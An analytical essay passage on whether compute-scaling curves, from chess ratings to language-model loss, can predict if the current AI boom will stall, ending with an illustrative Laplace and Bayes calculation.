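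In 2005, Ken Thompson recalled his rough calculation from the early 1980s that a chess program would need to search 12 or 13 half-moves ahead to play at world-championship level. Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12, though it followed some forcing lines to about 40. Thompson knew Deep Blue's result by then, but the calculation follows naturally from his experiments.

The chess curve was good for forecasting the speed required but poor for forecasting the date, because it contained no information about when someone would design the chips and pay for them.

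Chess programs show diminishing returns both below and above human level. In an experiment with the 2013 program Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 rating points. The gain from a doubling fell to 208 points at a rating of about 2,100, 136 at about 2,640, and 79 at about 3,120. Ken Thompson was right that the gains shrink, although later machines did better than Belle's curve implied.

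### Exponentially more computing in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected decades of results from five fields. In each field, multiplying the computing power by a constant factor added a constant amount to the score.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing accounts for | Data points |
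|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error 0.33 °F lower | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | Drilling success 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

The chess slope is close to the 257 points that Belle's figures imply, even though the data run from 1957 to 2019 and cover many different programs. The evidence from weather forecasting is also convincing. The average three-day error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and there is a physical reason why forecasting needs so much computation, since doubling the model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much.

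The protein and oil results need more caution. The protein figure is based on five systems because only those, out of around 200 papers, were described in enough detail to estimate their computing. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped three because their data were too sparse or unreliable, leaving only BP. They also estimate that finding oil with a fixed amount of computing got harder by 14 percentage points a year. Over two decades that adds up to 280 points, which is impossible for a success rate between 0 and 100%, so the slope for BP shouldn't be taken literally.

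Computing power and algorithms improved over the same years in all five fields, so the percentages attributed to computing from plots of score against computing power also include gains from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues argue that experiments within each field show that computing causes gains. That is surely true, but it doesn't establish how large computing's share is. They cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. Much of the progress in chess therefore came from algorithms that played better with the same computing power.

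Their chess slope shows how far off Simon's ten-year prediction was in 1957. Computing power for chess grew by about 38% a year, or 25-fold in a decade, which adds about 340 rating points. A world champion was more than 1,500 points above the programs of the time. Simon could have seen from even a rough measurement of the slope that ten years was far too short unless somebody found much better methods or built much faster machines.

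Deep learning's smooth scaling is therefore less unusual than it looks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The same rule would describe chess programs in the 1980s, with rating in place of intelligence.

### Why the chess curve stayed in chess

Deep Blue's 480 chess chips had the rules of chess in their wiring and a scoring formula designed for chess positions, so a faster chip could search further ahead only in chess. Applying the same approach to scheduling or translation would have required new moves, a new scoring formula and probably new chips. The extra half-moves would also have helped by a different amount, because the 200 points came from how chess games are won and lost.

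Shannon chose chess in 1950 partly because he hoped to develop techniques for practical problems, and some search techniques did transfer. But the curve for chess didn't apply to other tasks, and nobody could use Deep Blue's rating to predict how well a computer would prove theorems or read handwriting.

Training on text works differently because one score covers many activities, and the developer doesn't have to write a formula for each. The table compares the two relationships.

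| | Chess rating against search speed | Loss against training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One game | Most things people write about |
| Cost of the input | About 6 times the speed for 200 points | About 49 times the compute to halve the reducible loss |
| Usefulness of the output | Predicts the chance of winning, which few people need | Predicts the error on text, and useful abilities only loosely |
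| Tests outside the fit | A roughly 200-fold extrapolation from Deep Thought to Deep Blue, with other changes along the way | A ten-thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4 with one training method |

Chess machines cost far less to build than frontier models cost to train. Deep Thought began with about $5,000 in seed money, and its predecessor, which won the 1987 North American championship, used parts worth no more than about $1,000. Faster chips then kept lowering the price of each extra half-move of search. Besides money, frontier labs need text, which is in limited supply. Thompson and colleagues point out that a field that needs exponentially more computing is in trouble if computing stops getting cheaper.

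Chess ratings are also easier to use in forecasts than a language model's loss, because they directly measure success at winning games. Forecasters have to convert loss into the abilities people care about, and that step is the weakest part of most forecasts about language models.

Loss curves cover much more than the chess curve did, and they have been tested under better controls. Breadth matters more for judging a boom. Investors in the 1980s were not funding chess programs, so a curve for chess alone, however accurate, could not justify investment in a whole industry.

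### Theorem proving, expert systems and the missing curves

Lighthill had already remarked that the combinatorial explosion cancelled out the gains from faster computers in theorem proving. That suggests the field did have a relationship between computing power and results, but an unfavourable one. A researcher in the 1960s could have counted the clauses a resolution program produced in each round and compared the total with the speed of the available machines. In the earlier invented example, a computer a thousand times faster would have completed about one more round.

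Haken's pigeonhole result of 1985 implies a similar curve. If computers double in speed every two years, a resolution program can handle about one more pigeonhole with each doubling, so progress is regular but slow.

But these curves relate effort to the size of the search, whereas researchers wanted programs that proved interesting theorems. The amount of searching needed to prove an interesting theorem was about as uncertain as the link between loss and ability is today. The Logic Theorist's result, 38 of 52 theorems proved, is a single data point, and papers of the period mostly reported which theorems a program had managed to prove. Long searches sometimes succeeded, as in 1996, when a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years.

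The theorem provers of the 1960s can therefore be described as having half of a measured relationship. Researchers knew that the programs needed a discouraging amount of computation, but had no scale for measuring the benefit. Some expected heuristics to overcome the computational demand, and in 1965 nobody could have proved them wrong.

A forecaster who extrapolated the growth rates would have correctly predicted that exhaustive theorem proving would run into trouble and that chess programs would succeed, but slowly and with a lot of computing power. The curves were good forecasting tools in both cases. But as the first stall shows, a regular relationship can predict a lack of progress, so the slope of a curve matters more than its existence.

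The same forecaster could not have predicted from counts of resolution clauses that theorem proving would become practical on hard problems once trained models learned which steps to try.

The second boom fits the premise better, because its central product, the expert system, seems to have lacked a measured relationship. A company could pay for more rules in a system such as XCON, but it had no tested formula for how much another thousand rules would improve the results, and rules for configuring computers were useless for anything else. Chess did have an excellent measured relationship, but it was commercially minor.

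Neural networks also had a measured relationship, in the learning curves for digit reading at Bell Laboratories in 1993, but they still went out of fashion for more than a decade. The curves were sound, but they covered one task and were extrapolated only fivefold, and few people outside the laboratory had a reason to spend much more money on training with more data.

### An illustrative update

A small calculation shows how much a tested curve might change a forecast. The numbers are chosen for simplicity and are not estimates of the real probability.

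Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting point. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the rule puts the probability of it happening next time at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Two stalls in two booms give a probability of 3/4 that the present boom will stall, or odds of 3 to 1. If a tested curve is three times as likely to appear in booms that last as in booms that stall, Bayes' rule divides those odds by three, and the probability falls to 1/2.

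| How many times likelier a tested curve is in booms that last | Probability of another stall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 23% |

The probability of a stall depends on the ratio in the first column, and the history of AI provides very little evidence about that ratio. If neither earlier boom had a tested curve, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4 chance of finding one in a boom that stalls. There are no completed examples of an AI boom that lasted, so the rule gives 1/2 for those. The ratio is then 2, and the probability of a stall is 60%.

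To reach a ratio of 3, we have to assume that three quarters of lasting booms have a tested curve, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the record. Even if all of them did, the ratio would be only 4. If we count the chess curve as part of the second boom, the chance that a stalling boom has a tested curve rises to 1/2, the ratio falls to 1, and having a curve doesn't help distinguish lasting booms from stalling ones.

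A defender of the argument can reply that the relevant evidence is a broad curve rather than any curve. Neither earlier boom had a broad one, so chess no longer counts and the ratio goes back to 2. The reply is fair, because breadth is a real difference and there are good reasons to think it matters. But it defines the evidence after looking at the case we want to judge, and with only two past cases, we can always find a feature that the present has and the past lacked.

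Even with cases from other technologies added, the result depends on which ones are chosen. Weather forecasting has improved for half a century by using exponentially more computing, which counts in favour of curves. Processor clock speeds also rose for decades, based on a well-understood relationship between a transistor's size and the power it needs, but levelled off around 2005 because the chips got too hot. The ratio will be higher if more of the chosen examples resemble weather forecasting than clock speeds.

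The starting figure of 3/4 is just as unreliable. The two stalls happened in the same field and partly for the same reasons, so they aren't independent trials. A forecaster in 2026 also has much direct evidence that the calculation leaves out, such as the models' results in mathematics and this year's faster fall in loss. That evidence deserves more weight than a count of two stalls.

The calculation also treats all stalls alike, but a boom can end because the technology stops improving or because people stop paying for it. A tested curve is evidence mainly about the technology. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for leading chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. Faster hardware would still have raised the programs' ratings, but after Kasparov lost, hardly anyone wanted to pay for it.
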